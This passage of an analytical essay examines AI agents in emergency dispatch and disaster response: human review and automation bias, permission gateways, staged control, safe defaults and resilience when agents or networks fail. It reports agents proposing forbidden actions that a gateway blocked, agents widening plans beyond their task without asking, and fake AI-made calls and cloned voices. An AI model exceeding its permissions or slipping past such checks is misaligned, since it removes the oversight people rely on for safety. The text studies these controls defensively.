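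The software is older than today's language models, and a newer system might raise fewer false alarms, but the dilemma for training would remain. Staff who have seen a system fail often become better at catching its errors, but they may also start to ignore it when it is right. Telling dispatchers to be more sceptical could therefore lead them to reject good proposals instead of accepting bad ones. They need to be able to tell the two apart, and general trust or distrust does not help with that.

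### What helps people tell good advice from bad

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, incentives and feedback helped people tell right advice from wrong. About half of the 450 online participants earned 20 cents and a chance in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0 per cent among the others, and accepted slightly more of the right advice. By the inequality, for review to help, the chatbot would have had to be wrong about 38 per cent of the time without incentives and feedback, and about 16 per cent of the time with them. The improvement was large, but people still followed more than half of the wrong advice.

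This experiment combined payment with feedback, so it cannot show which had the larger effect. In the experiment described by The Next Web, payment alone raised accuracy only from 9 to 16 per cent, which suggests that feedback may matter more, although the two studies used different questions. Emergency services can hardly provide feedback on the choice between two ambulances, but they can on some other decisions. Copenhagen, for example, could compare each alert with the national cardiac arrest registry and tell the dispatcher the next day whether she had been right.

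A service can also ask the dispatcher to decide before she sees the proposal. Sterz and colleagues explain that seeing a machine's output early anchors people's judgment and draws their attention to evidence that agrees with it. Making people think first seems to reduce this effect, but they like the system less and take longer to decide. The delay matters less while the crew is still getting into its vehicle.

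Another design gives the reviewer fewer decisions. In *conformal prediction*, the software returns a set of options that has a guaranteed minimum probability of containing the right one. If the set has one option, the software acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which this made people and software together more accurate on certain tasks. In a dispatch centre, the agent might send an ambulance to a clear case of cardiac arrest without approval, but offer the dispatcher two choices for a patient who has fainted. She would no longer approve hundreds of obvious orders, which should leave her more attention for the difficult ones. But the guarantee applies to the average over many cases, so it would not protect a patient with unusual symptoms for whom the software returns a single, wrong option.

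### What ambulance crews expect

Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 US emergency medical technicians and paramedics in June and July 2025. Fifteen worried that AI would add to their mental workload or distract them, and four thought that using it would take too long, especially if they had to check its answers against another source. Seven said that AI had saved them time or mental effort. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the good experiences came mostly when people had time, and the worries were about situations when they wouldn't. Most of the 25 had used AI for studying, writing or training, and only six had used it for emergency medical work, mainly for reports and looking things up.

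Nineteen doubted AI's accuracy, and nine feared that staff, particularly those with less experience, would rely on it too much and lose skills. Nine were concerned about legal liability. One paramedic imagined following an AI's recommendation that turned out to be wrong and said, "I'm still the one who's, you know, held liable for it."

Nine of the 25 clinicians interviewed also challenged the idea that people rise to the occasion in an emergency, and said that they fall back on their training and protocols. If so, crews under stress will probably not follow a general instruction to "check the AI", but may still carry out a specific check they have practised many times. Crews already have some practice in doubting what they are told. Nineteen of the clinicians described how information gets distorted between the caller, the dispatcher and the ambulance, and they have learned to assess each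 patient for themselves on arrival.

Some of them would reverse the roles and have AI check people's work. A paramedic would choose a drug dose, and the software would warn her if the dose did not suit the patient's weight. She would form her own judgment before seeing the software's assessment, as Sterz and colleagues recommend. She could still dismiss a correct warning, as the dispatchers in Copenhagen did.

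### Does a rule that people must approve protect anyone?

These experiments are consistent with Ben Green's criticism of oversight rules. Sterz and colleagues report that he examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found that they restrict fully automated decisions and emphasise human discretion. He argues that there is little evidence that people can reliably combine their abilities with a system's to improve decisions. Oversight may then give the public little protection while making flawed systems look legitimate. Sterz and colleagues also cite the irony that organisations often introduce AI to get better decisions than people make, and then appoint the same people to supervise it.

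The argument might apply to an emergency service as follows. A county wants to buy a dispatch agent that often misjudges calls from people with strong accents. When somebody objects, the county answers that a dispatcher will have to approve every order. It buys the agent, and no one fixes the fault because catching the errors is now the dispatcher's job. She has five seconds for each order and approves nearly all of them. The callers get the same wrong decisions they would have received from the agent alone, but the county can say a human made them.

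Longo describes how this can happen without bad faith. An organisation turns a principle such as meaningful human control into audit trails and checklists, and these become prompts on the operator's screen. The operator keeps the formal responsibility but loses the practical means to interrupt or disagree. As a remedy, Green proposes requiring evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on their oversight. This would shift the burden of proof from the dispatcher to the institution that wants to use the agent.

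The computer scientist Thomas Manzini, who has also worked as a firefighter and emergency medical technician, is much less worried about imperfect AI. His team at Texas A&M University built CLARKE, a system that detects damage to buildings and roads in drone images. They trained it on images of about 21,000 buildings from ten disasters and used it in Florida and Pennsylvania during Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. According to Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data*, a drone team can bring back 350 gigabytes of images, far more than officials can study before deciding where to send help. CLARKE turns the images into damage scores and maps.

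In tabletop exercises, emergency managers in Florida told Manzini and his colleagues that they could work with 50 per cent accuracy if they had the information within a day. The researchers had expected errors to be a serious obstacle. Manzini concludes that existing models are good enough to use in disaster response alongside human judgment.

Whether 50 per cent accuracy is useful depends on the task. If the system sorts buildings into five levels of damage, a random guess would be right about 20 per cent of the time, so 50 per cent is informative. If it only reports whether a road is passable, 50 per cent could be no better than tossing a coin. More importantly, the exercises measured managers' willingness to accept errors, which is different from their ability to notice them. The volunteers in the smoke-filled hallway were also very tolerant of the robot's mistakes.

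Manzini is right only if officials have no better information in time and can correct a mistake before it does much harm. Both conditions seem plausible for many uses of a damage map. If the map marks an intact street as destroyed, an inspection team wastes a trip and reports back. But if officials use the same map to decide which houses not to search, an error could kill someone. Manzini's argument also requires officials to remember how unreliable the map is after working with it for 12 hours. Manzini's exercises do not test whether they would, and the research on automation bias gives reason to doubt it.

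Green's argument holds only if reviewers catch few errors under real working conditions and the agency would have rejected or repaired the system without the promise of review. The experiments make the first condition likely when people have seconds to decide and seldom learn whether they were right. If the county would have bought the same agent anyway, even a weak reviewer could be better than none, as long as she does not reject too many good orders.

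Both men may be right about different decisions. The managers who used CLARKE's maps were setting priorities over hours and could compare the maps with reports from the ground. A dispatcher who approves orders during a storm doesn't have that much time or a second source to check. A service that wants to rely on her approval could test it by planting errors in simulated calls and counting how many she catches and how many good orders she rejects. With 100 planted errors, it would know her detection rate to within about ten percentage points. The test would have to run at the pace of a storm, since she may catch most of the errors on a quiet afternoon but very few when a new order arrives every five seconds.

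## Limits that keep agents subordinate to people

If a dispatcher misses most of the planted errors when working at the speed a storm requires, a second approval button will not help her much. Her service can instead decide in advance which actions an agent may take without her, how far each may go, and when the agent must stop and ask. Software can apply these forms of prior control to every action as fast as the agent works.

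### Permissions by consequence and reversibility

To set an agent's limits, a service can start by asking how much harm a mistaken action would do and whether anyone could undo it. If an agent moves an idle ambulance to the wrong station, a dispatcher can send it back. If it orders a hospital to evacuate, cancelling the order 20 minutes later may not help a patient staff have already moved out of intensive care. So the agent could move idle ambulances by itself but would need a person's approval to order an evacuation.

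An action's risk and how hard it is to reverse can both change during an incident. Moving one ambulance is harmless when eight are idle but risky when only two are. A dispatcher can easily reverse the move in its first minute, but after a 20-minute drive the ambulance needs another 20 minutes to return. An agent's permission to reposition ambulances should therefore depend on how many would remain and how far the ambulance being moved would travel.

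*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates what an agent can do from how independently it may do it. Limiting an agent's abilities can make it safe to give it more independence. For example, an agent that drafts public alerts but has no connection to the alerting system could work unsupervised overnight, because the worst it could do is write a bad draft.

When the service decides what an agent may do without approval, it has to consider how long a person would have to intervene as well as how serious the consequences could be. If it considered only the consequences, it would send every grave decision to a person, including those that nobody could review in time, such as earthquake alerts.

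### Actions authorised in advance

An agent with permission to act alone still needs bounds. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose writing them into a specification that is separate from the agents. It lists which tools, data and other agents each agent may use, where a person must approve, whether an agent may create further agents, and how much time and money the system may spend. They call the behaviour that the specification permits the *behavioural envelope*. The system should do only what falls into both of these sets:

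what the agents might propose ∩ what the specification permits.

The envelope covers sequences of actions as well as single ones. To address the interaction problem, for example, a bound might limit the agent to moving two ambulances out of any district in half an hour.

A limit is much weaker if it is only an instruction to the language model, because the model may misread it or fail to follow it. Luo and Leon-Garcia therefore route the agents' actions through a gateway, which can allow an action, block it, change it or hold it for a person. If an agent requested 12 ambulances from a neighbouring county and its limit was four, the gateway could reduce the request to four. It would have to notify the agent, which might otherwise plan around eight ambulances that are not coming. According to STEP Collaborative (2026), a group at George Mason University, most agentic systems have no component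 that can block an action before it happens.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which block an action or send it to a person, from soft rules, which only produce a warning or a risk signal. "Never take the last ambulance" can be a hard rule because software can count ambulances. "Do not alarm the public needlessly" requires judgment, and a second language model checking for compliance could also be wrong.

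### Asking again when the plan grows

When an agent revises its plans, the permission a person gave it earlier may no longer fit what it is doing. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that people cannot hand over authority to such an agent just once. It proposes *staged control*, in which people can pause or take back the agent's authority at predefined points, such as when the agent is about to extend its plan beyond the original task, commit resources irreversibly, or delegate work to other systems.

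Suppose a county tells an agent to find beds for the residents of one care home during a flood. The agent would have to ask the county again before planning for two more homes, signing a coach contract that the county cannot cancel, or letting the coach company's own agent choose the routes. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that nobody reviews the intermediate results in a chain of delegating agents, so delegation needs particular care. Luo and Leon-Garcia would give each new agent only the access its task requires and limit how many times agents can pass work on.

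Lou and colleagues also warn of *oversight decoupling*, in which a supervisor and an agent agree about the state of the incident, but the way the agent makes decisions has changed unnoticed. A clear status report can then make the supervisor feel in control. A checkpoint would at least make her look at the plan again.

Staged control works only if something detects that the agent has reached a checkpoint. If the agent treats the two extra care homes as part of its original task, it will not request approval. A service could use ordinary software to check for triggers such as a new address, a signed contract or a message to an outside system. It could also make every permission expire after two hours. Lou and colleagues present staged control as a research direction and report no test of it.

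### When nobody answers

An agent that asks for permission may not get a reply, so the service has to decide beforehand what the agent should do without one. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends combining a fast layer for immediate safety with a slower one for planning, and setting time limits and rules for when the system falls back on a safe default. For instance, a drone that gets no reply might hover, return or land.

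Doing nothing is often the default, but it can be more dangerous than acting. As with earthquake alerts, the safer choice depends on how the harm from a needless action compares with the harm from a missed one, and on how often the agent is right. A service may not be able to estimate how often the agent is right in rare emergencies.

If the agent acts when it gets no reply, a busy supervisor may get used to letting requests expire, which approves them unread. If the agent waits, help may stop when she is too busy to answer. A service can sometimes avoid choosing between these defaults by having the agent prepare without committing. For example, the agent could ask a coach company to have drivers ready before anyone has decided whether to evacuate.

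### Rules that send hard cases to a person

Some cases should go to a person however confident the agent is. For example, a fixed rule might refer every call with an unconfirmed address. An agent can also refer cases it is unsure about, which *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* recommends where nobody can specify in advance when a person will be needed. The paper also notes that people lose trust in an agent that refers cases too often or too vaguely. Both kinds of referral are useful, because rules can't anticipate every case and an agent that is confident but wrong won't refer the case itself.

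Referrals reduce the number of decisions people face, but each remaining decision takes longer. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent makes 12 proposals a minute and refers one in ten, and that each referred case takes a minute to settle. That creates 1.2 minutes of work every minute, too much for one person. If the agent referred one in 20, that person would be busy 60 per cent of the time. A service that adds a new referral trigger after every mistake could gradually bring back the overload that the rules were meant to prevent.

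### Three designs that combine the limits

NAMUR, a Danish research project, is developing drones for search, rescue and firefighting that a person can direct in ordinary language. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype with five agents. A coordinator agent breaks the operator's command into tasks. A spatial agent finds the relevant places on a map that also shows the drones and tracked responders, and a swarm agent selects the drones. An events agent tracks scheduled orders, and a summariser records what happened.

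The language models call ordinary software tools to calculate distances and flight paths, which makes failures easier to predict and reproduce. The models do not fly the drones, and the operator sees and confirms each proposed action before any drone moves. Merritt and colleagues also call for conservative defaults and clear boundaries for escalation. They drew on earlier work with Danish and Spanish emergency services and have demonstrated the system with real vehicles, but their position paper does not measure how well operators catch a bad plan.

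They also hope that a single operator will supervise a whole fleet, which will be hard if she has to confirm every movement. She could confirm one search pattern for ten drones instead of ten separate flights, though a larger plan takes longer to check. Scheduled orders can also become outdated. If she orders at three o'clock that every drone return at six, one of them might be hovering over a survivor when six comes. Such orders should probably require a second confirmation if the situation has changed.

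Luo and Leon-Garcia's design relies less on approvals. In their disaster scenario, agents sort reports, allocate crews, assess damage and communicate with other agencies. Fixed rules handle routine assignments, and a language model adapts the system to surprises. For example, when sensors detect a chemical release at a building that crews are due to evacuate, the model adds a hazardous-materials agent. A separate checker with fixed rules confirms that the specification permits this kind of agent. The model cannot widen its own permissions, because somebody else must authorise any change to the specification.

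The new agent cannot identify the chemical, so it consults an agent at a neighbouring agency. The system then recommends evacuating several city blocks. Evacuations always require human approval, so the gateway holds the order and shows the incident commander the reasons for it. She approves it within the time limit and adds another block. Meanwhile, the system keeps dispatching standard equipment without asking for approval. The scenario does not test what happens when the commander is too busy to answer in time.

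Luo and Leon-Garcia ran a prototype of the emergency scenario 50 times. In half of the runs, they showed every agent tools that it had no permission to use. The agents proposed 45 forbidden actions in those runs and seven in the 25 ordinary runs, and the gateway stopped all 52. The ordinary runs all took different paths, which suggests why nobody could approve every path beforehand. But a script stood in for the human reviewers and approved about four requests per run, so the prototype shows only that the gateway can enforce rules that software can check exactly. They state that the prototype is not an evaluation of performance or security.

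SYNTHComm is a military proposal for sharing command between people and AI. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes five levels of autonomy, from software that gathers data to systems that adapt and act by themselves. At the middle level, the system carries out limited tasks, and people must review its work at set points. At the highest level, people take no part at the moment of action and rely on testing before deployment and limits in doctrine. The model requires human checkpoints at defined thresholds, outputs people can understand, and logs they can audit.

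Annett and Giordano would adjust autonomy to the mission, with more human involvement when risk is high and more autonomy when time is short. A flash flood is both risky and urgent, so these two rules conflict in the cases that matter most to a civil service. The service would need a way to choose between them, such as asking whether a person has enough time to improve the decision. Annett and Giordano report no test of their model.

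### A structured agent against 61 people

An agent can stay within its bounds and still choose badly. Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues (2025), in *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management*, tested whether a fixed structure helps software choose well. They divide a disaster *Scenario* into five *Levels*, each with one decision:

1. Is a social-media post informative about the disaster?
2. What kind of humanitarian matter does a post concern?
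3. How severe is the damage in a post from the ground?
4. Does a satellite image show major damage?
5. Does a drone image show a destroyed building?

At each Level, a classifier called an *Enabler* gives every option a confidence score. A *Decision Maker* then chooses an option or requests more data. Dcruz and colleagues trained the Decision Maker by reinforcement learning, using points as rewards. It gained one point for a correct choice, lost one for requesting data, and lost five for a wrong choice, which also ended the Scenario.

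The posts came from seven disasters in 2017, the satellite images from 19 events, and the drone images from Hurricane Michael. For comparison, 61 people made the same kinds of decisions in a web application without the Enablers' scores. Twelve of them were "stakeholders" involved in rescue or relief, 19 were disaster victims, and 30 were volunteers.

The agent was right 88 per cent of the time and the people 63.34 per cent, a gap of about 25 percentage points. Dcruz and colleagues report this as 38.93 per cent higher accuracy, which is a relative figure. Software that took each Enabler's highest-scoring option was right 82 per cent of the time, so about 19 of the 25 points came from the classifiers and only six from the trained Decision Maker. The people never saw the scores, so the study cannot show how well they would have done with them.

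Some of the other figures are inconsistent. Dcruz and colleagues report that 1,736 of 1,809 Scenarios earned the maximum score of 5, but also that the average score was 1.4. Even if every other Scenario earned the minimum score of −5, the average would be about 4.6. If the agent is right 88 per cent of the time at each Level and its errors are independent, it completes all five Levels only about 53 per cent of the time.

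The claim of 60.94 per cent greater stability is also doubtful. It rests on the standard deviation of accuracy, which fell from 0.3841 with the simple method to 0.15 with the agent. But 0.3841 is the standard deviation of single right-or-wrong decisions at 82 per cent accuracy, and at 88 per cent it would be about 0.32. The agent's figure was therefore probably calculated from averages of several decisions, which would explain most of the apparent gain.

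Testing software on old posts and images can show whether it sorts them as human annotators did, and which kinds it gets wrong. Here the Enablers recognised 89 per cent of the posts about damaged infrastructure but only 51 per cent of those about affected people, and they found 47 per cent of the destroyed buildings in drone images. The agent never requested more data during the evaluation, although in live use it should hesitate over such cases.

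The test cannot show whether anyone would have been rescued sooner. Each Level used a random record, so a Scenario did not follow a single incident, and choosing a label did not dispatch a crew. The data also left out people who could not post. The results might justify letting such software sort incoming reports if people can look at the reports again, but not letting it decide alone which buildings to search. Dcruz and colleagues call for safety mechanisms for irreversible decisions.

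### One agent with three powers

Suppose a county gives one agent the power to reposition ambulances, call for mutual aid (help from neighbouring services) and issue an evacuation notice. At 14:00 a warehouse containing chemicals catches fire. (The case and its numbers are invented, and a real county would have to fit the limits to its own laws and decide who signs for each permission.)

Repositioning is the easiest action to reverse, so the agent may move up to two ambulances per district in half an hour on its own. It moves two of the four ambulances in a southern district towards the fire. When it tries to move a third, the gateway blocks the move and refers it to a dispatcher.

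The agent estimates that it needs six more ambulances from the next county. That county would lose cover, and its crews would need half an hour to drive back, so the agent may request only two on its own. It requests those two and asks the duty officer about the other four. The next county's agent then offers to manage both fleets together. Accepting would delegate authority to an outside system, so the first agent has to ask the duty officer again.

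At 14:10 the wind turns, and the forecast shows smoke reaching a housing estate at 14:30. The agent may draft an evacuation notice but needs the incident commander's approval to send it, because moving residents would extend its plan beyond medical cover and an evacuation is hard to reverse. Residents need 12 minutes to leave and the county wants two minutes to spare, which leaves six of the 20 minutes for the decision. The commander has the first three minutes to answer. If she doesn't, her deputy has the other three. If two wind sensors had disagreed, the forecast would also have gone to a specialist under a hard rule.

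Neither of them answers. At 14:16 the agent sends the message the county prepared for this situation, which tells residents to go indoors and close their windows. When the commander reads the request at 14:20, it is too late to evacuate safely. The county in effect made the decision when it chose this default, so it should have chosen it as carefully as it would an evacuation order.

The limits can also fail where the two counties meet. Both agents might count the same reserve ambulance as available, and each could promise it to someone without exceeding its own limits. To prevent this, the counties would need a shared count of vehicles.

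| Limit | What it needs from people | Speed problem it addresses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions by consequence and reversibility | Ranking actions and updating the ranking as conditions change | Volume: routine actions no longer wait for approval | A harmless action becomes risky but keeps its old permission |
| Actions authorised in advance | Writing exact bounds, including totals over many actions | Latency and volume; interaction only where totals are limited | The agent chooses badly within its bounds, or several agents' bounds do not fit together |
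| Renewed authorisation | Being available at checkpoints and understanding the plan so far | Interaction: small steps that add up to a large commitment | Nothing detects that the plan has grown, or requests pile up |
| Safe defaults | Deciding beforehand which error to accept and how long to wait | Latency | People stop answering, or the default rules out a better choice |
| Fixed rules for hard cases | Choosing the triggers and keeping staff free to respond | Volume: people see fewer cases | A hard case looks ordinary, or a bad night sets off every rule at once |

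### Cases nobody foresaw

Critics can object that people set limits on agents for the emergencies they expect, while judgment matters most in unexpected ones. Lou and colleagues give this objection some support, arguing that nobody can fully specify in advance what an agent will do because it revises its plans as it works.

But people can set a bound without anticipating the situation if the bound restricts the action. The county can require approval for every evacuation without having imagined a chemical fire. If the specification permits only the actions it lists, the gateway will block any new action the agent proposes, such as using school buses to move patients, or refer it to a person. A person can still approve the idea if it is good, but the delay may be harmful if the buses are needed immediately.

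The objection is stronger when an unforeseen situation makes an ordinary action dangerous. Suppose the agent sends two ambulances to wait at a station that turns out to be in the path of the smoke. It has permission to reposition them and stays within the limit, and nothing triggers a referral because nobody thought to connect ambulance stations with wind direction. An experienced dispatcher might have noticed the problem if she were doing the work herself, but she no longer sees these moves.

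A service can reduce this danger by automatically narrowing the agent's permissions when there are signs of trouble, whatever the cause. These signs could include call volumes that far exceed those in its tests, sensors that disagree or reports from crews that its instructions make no sense. A crew that smells chemicals on the way to the station should be able to stop and have a dispatcher suspend further moves. These measures give people more to do just as the incident becomes harder to understand, so the service would have to keep some experienced staff free of routine work, even though it may have bought the agent to save on staff.

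## Resilience when an agent, a network or a person fails

Experienced staff who are free of routine work can step in when an agent misjudges an incident. A service needs them even more when the agent or its network stops working. *Resilience* is a response organisation's capacity to keep working and adapt when events exceed its plans. An agent can add to that capacity, for instance by answering calls when every call-taker is busy, but it also brings new kinds of failure.

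### Reliability, robustness and resilience

David Woods, who helped found resilience engineering, distinguishes reliability, robustness and resilience in *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), an interview in Increment. Reliability is a record of the past. If a dispatch agent worked for 99.9 per cent of last year, it was down for about nine hours. The percentage is the same whether those hours fell on quiet nights or during a storm, and next year may be different. Robustness is the ability to withstand a known threat. For example, a second data line keeps the service running when a digger cuts the first. Resilience is the ability to stretch when an event goes beyond both the normal plan and the contingency plan. If a flood destroys both data lines, dispatchers might extend the service in a way nobody planned by spreading the ambulances along the high ground and passing calls to them by radio.

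Many people use "resilience" more loosely. *Four concepts for resilience* (Woods, 2015) found that some mean recovery after a shock and others mean robustness. Woods uses it to mean this ability to stretch, or the ability to keep adapting as conditions change. Improving one of these can weaken another. Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of composite power poles, which are sturdier than wooden ones but cost more and are harder to replace.

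According to Erik Hollnagel's *Resilience Engineering* (2010), a resilient organisation must be able to respond to events, monitor what is changing, anticipate threats further ahead, and learn from what has happened. An organisation that lacks any one of these four abilities is not resilient, however good it is at the others. For example, a dispatch centre with an excellent paper procedure for working without its agent might still lose half an hour because nobody noticed that the agent had stopped.

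### Why good performance can end suddenly

For Woods, the opposite of resilience is *brittleness*. A brittle system performs well up to its limits and then collapses. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2018) explains this through *saturation*, the point at which current events have used up all of a system's capacity to respond, leaving none for the next event.

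Suppose, for illustration, that a centre receives 100 calls an hour, each dispatcher can handle ten, and nobody hangs up. An agent takes 70 of the calls, so the centre has cut its staff from 12 dispatchers to four, who handle the other 30. If the agent fails, the four can handle only 40 calls an hour, so after one hour 60 callers are waiting and the next one faces a wait of an hour and a half. If the agent had been taking only 30 calls and the centre had kept eight dispatchers, 20 callers would be waiting after an hour and the next would wait 15 minutes. The wait is longer in the first case because the centre has fewer dispatchers to take over the agent's calls.

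Until that day, the first centre looks better because it answers the same calls with half the staff. Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, argues that when organisations pursue efficiency, their average performance usually improves, but large collapses make up a growing share of their failures. Staff also hide the weakness by quietly fixing small problems, so managers may cut the people who were preventing a collapse.

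In the lecture abstract *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods says he has pointed out since 1987 that brittleness hampers autonomous systems in risky work, and that people keep expecting the next advance in AI to remove it. He may be too pessimistic about the software. Today's language models cope with far more unexpected input than anything available in 1987, and his evidence consists mostly of case studies, which cannot show how often brittleness occurs. But in the dispatch example, the centre would collapse when the agent was unavailable, even if the agent's judgment were perfect.

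### Lost connections and shared faults

Well before AI agents, a single software fault could cut off emergency calls across several states. In April 2014, a facility in Colorado that routed 911 calls stopped passing them to 81 call centres in seven states. The outage lasted up to six hours, and more than 6,600 calls failed to get through. The Federal Communications Commission traced the outage to a counter in the routing software that had reached a preset limit. A second facility in Miami could take over the calls, but the system did not switch to it automatically, and poor alarms delayed engineers in finding the fault. In Hollnagel's terms, the company was able to respond but did not monitor its system well enough to know that it needed to.

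An AI agent can be harder to monitor than a telephone switch because it may keep giving plausible orders based on outdated data. The service therefore has to check the agent's data as well as whether the agent is running. For example, separate software could compare the age of the data with a set limit.

A backup agent adds little if it shares the first one's faults, as with the extra sensors behind the false Nevada alert. A standard calculation from reliability engineering, here with invented figures, illustrates this. Suppose each of two agents is down for 1 per cent of the year, or about 88 hours. If their failures are independent, both are down together for 1 per cent of 1 per cent of the year, or about 53 minutes. If a tenth of each agent's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as the same cloud provider, both are down together for about nine and a half hours, nearly 11 times as long.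 Two companies can sell a county products that seem different but run on the same language model, and the county may not find out until both stop working.

A shared fault also weakens mutual aid. Woods holds that no unit can have enough capacity to handle every surprise alone, so each needs neighbours who are willing and able to help. After a mass-casualty accident, an emergency room needs staff, space and equipment from the rest of the hospital. Ambulance services rely on neighbouring counties in the same way. If five counties use the same model provider and it fails, all five will need help at the same time.

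### Unfamiliar events and invented ones

An agent can also fail while running normally if it meets an event unlike anything in its training data. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review for the European Commission by scientists working for Europe's academies, concluded that AI does well at standardised tasks with plenty of data, such as those in frequent floods and wildfires. The review judged AI not yet well suited to new situations or ones without suitable training data. A system that forecasts floods well in one river basin may fail in another where the hydrology or sensor coverage is different.

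*Roadmap Towards Responsible AI in Crisis Resilience Management* (Lee, Comes and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem with damage assessment. A model that has learned what a damaged building looks like in one region may over- or underestimate damage where people build differently, and officials may then send help to the wrong places. The paper also warns that overlapping crises, such as a pandemic and a heatwave, can have combined effects that designers did not consider when they studied each hazard alone.

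People struggle with new situations too. Woods recalls that in early 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent hospitals revised COVID-19 guidance several times a day, faster than they could absorb it. Doctors formed informal networks to compare treatments and changed their practice as they learned. An agent may have less information about a new disease than those doctors had, and it may be unable to consult anyone unless somebody has built that step into its work.

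In *Building Resilience to AI's Disruptions to Emergency Response*, Reddish (2025), a firefighter who worked for the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, warns that AI could flood 911 centres with fake calls that staff cannot tell from real ones. He asks whether a department should answer the tenth report of a building fire after nine fakes. If there is still a one in ten chance that the call is real, the department almost certainly should, because missing a real fire would do much more harm than making ten wasted trips. But if all ten calls arrive together and the department has only six engines, it cannot answer them all.

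A call-answering agent would help with the first part of this problem, since it can talk to 100 callers at once. If it can also send engines, it could empty every fire station in the county within a minute. A limit on how many engines it may commit to unconfirmed incidents would prevent that, but could leave a real caller without an engine if nobody else confirms the report.

Reddish also describes a cloned voice that impersonates a station officer and orders a crew to drive across town for training. He recommends that crews verify any unusual order by calling back on a known number. An agent that takes spoken instructions should follow the same rule.

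It is hard to judge how likely such attacks are. In January 2025 the Center for AI Policy and Fairfax County, Virginia, ran a tabletop exercise that took officials through several scenarios. Beforehand, 87 per cent of the emergency responders surveyed were at most slightly concerned about AI disrupting their work. By the end, the overwhelming majority were significantly more concerned and thought a disruption possible within six months. But the Center for AI Policy campaigns on AI risks, and Reddish cites no case in which machine-made calls had overwhelmed a centre.

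### Search robots with and without an operator

Two experiments with robots show what a person adds when a machine reaches its limits and how people react when they lose contact with it. Both predate the current generation of AI agents, so their results are better evidence about people than about what machines can now do.

In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) analysed 16 search missions with a robot team built for a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Four were hour-long cave runs that the team had already completed, and the other 12 formed the experiment. In each 30-minute experimental mission, three or four ground robots searched a course in Brisbane for 16 objects, including ropes, helmets and a mannequin representing a survivor. Two expert operators each ran six missions. In half of them, the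 operator could redirect the robots or drive them by hand. In the other half, the robots chose their own routes, but the operator still confirmed each object they reported.

The teams found 90 of 96 objects with an operator in charge. Robinson and colleagues report that they found 81 without one, but the mission-by-mission lists add up to 79. The two extra objects seem to be ones that the operator confirmed after time had run out. Observers had to stop a robot for safety twice in the missions with an operator and three times in those without, far too few events to show a difference.

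Most of the difference in objects found comes from one pair of missions. On the second course, the same operator's team found 14 objects when he could intervene and seven when he could not. In the mission without intervention, the robots had trouble getting past a narrow gap left by an added obstacle. They found their sixth object after about 12 minutes and no other for nearly 13 minutes after that. In the other five pairs together, the teams with an operator found 76 of 80 objects and those without found 72, according to the lists. The operators therefore made little difference to the count in most missions, but in one their intervention probably accounted for about half the objects found. An average over all the missions would obscure this brittleness.

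Intervening can also make things worse. One operator recalled an earlier cave run in which he and his colleagues lost confidence in the robots, took over and rolled them, damaging the hardware. After watching the autonomous missions, the operators said they trusted the robots more and would intervene less in future. That would be sensible on most courses, but it would leave them with less practice for a course like the second.

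The study tested only two operators, both experts with about 100 hours of experience, so it cannot show how an ordinary firefighter would perform. Each operator ran the mission with operator control first, then the autonomous mission on the same course. By the second mission he knew where the objects were, which may partly explain why he reviewed the robots' reports faster.

### Three minutes without contact

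The Brisbane researchers placed radio relays around the course in advance, so they did not test lost communications. Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, with 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter in Bristol. Each participant inspected a room for imaginary gas leaks with two small wheeled robots, and had to call a robot over to help at five of the ten inspection points. Hidden experimenters drove the robots, and nobody seems to have suspected it.

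For half of the participants, the robots stopped responding between the third and sixth minutes, though they continued their round of the room. The tablet showed "Possible communications problem", and anyone who called a robot saw a message that it was unavailable.

People who lost contact sent the two robots about 35 messages in total, compared with about 12 in the other group. They took 8 minutes 28 seconds to finish, compared with 6 minutes 15 seconds for the other group. They completed about as many joint inspections as the others, apparently mostly by returning to them once the robots answered again. Afterwards they trusted the robots less than the other group did. Some thought the robots selfish or rude, and one began to doubt their integrity after three or four failed calls.

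Participants' most common first reaction was to call the other robot, which had the same fault. A dispatcher might likewise turn to a backup agent that shares a network with the failed one. Repeated messages like these could also overload a damaged network if dozens of crews kept sending them. A better message would have told participants what the robots were doing, what they would do next and when to try again.

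In interviews, several people said they partly regained their trust when the robots came back. One said they would go back to "half trust". The questionnaires cannot confirm this because participants answered them only before and after the whole task. The stakes were also low, and a firefighter in real smoke might react much more strongly.

### A human backup who is out of practice

Continuity plans often make people the final fallback, with dispatchers taking over if the agent fails. Hollnagel's checklist for the ability to respond includes questions that test such a plan and can't be answered from a duty roster alone: how quickly is the full response available, how long can people sustain it, and how does the organisation maintain and verify their readiness?

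Research in other fields suggests that disuse harms some skills more than others. In 2014 the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand mostly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors in Poland who had begun to use AI during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4 per cent of examinations, compared with 28.4 per cent before they started using AI. The study was observational, so other changes in the clinics may have contributed to the drop.

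Neither group worked in dispatch, but dispatchers rely heavily on the kind of mental task that the pilots struggled with. After six months of watching an agent, a dispatcher could probably still use the radio and type an order, but she might no longer keep track in her head of which ambulances are about to come free and which district is running short.

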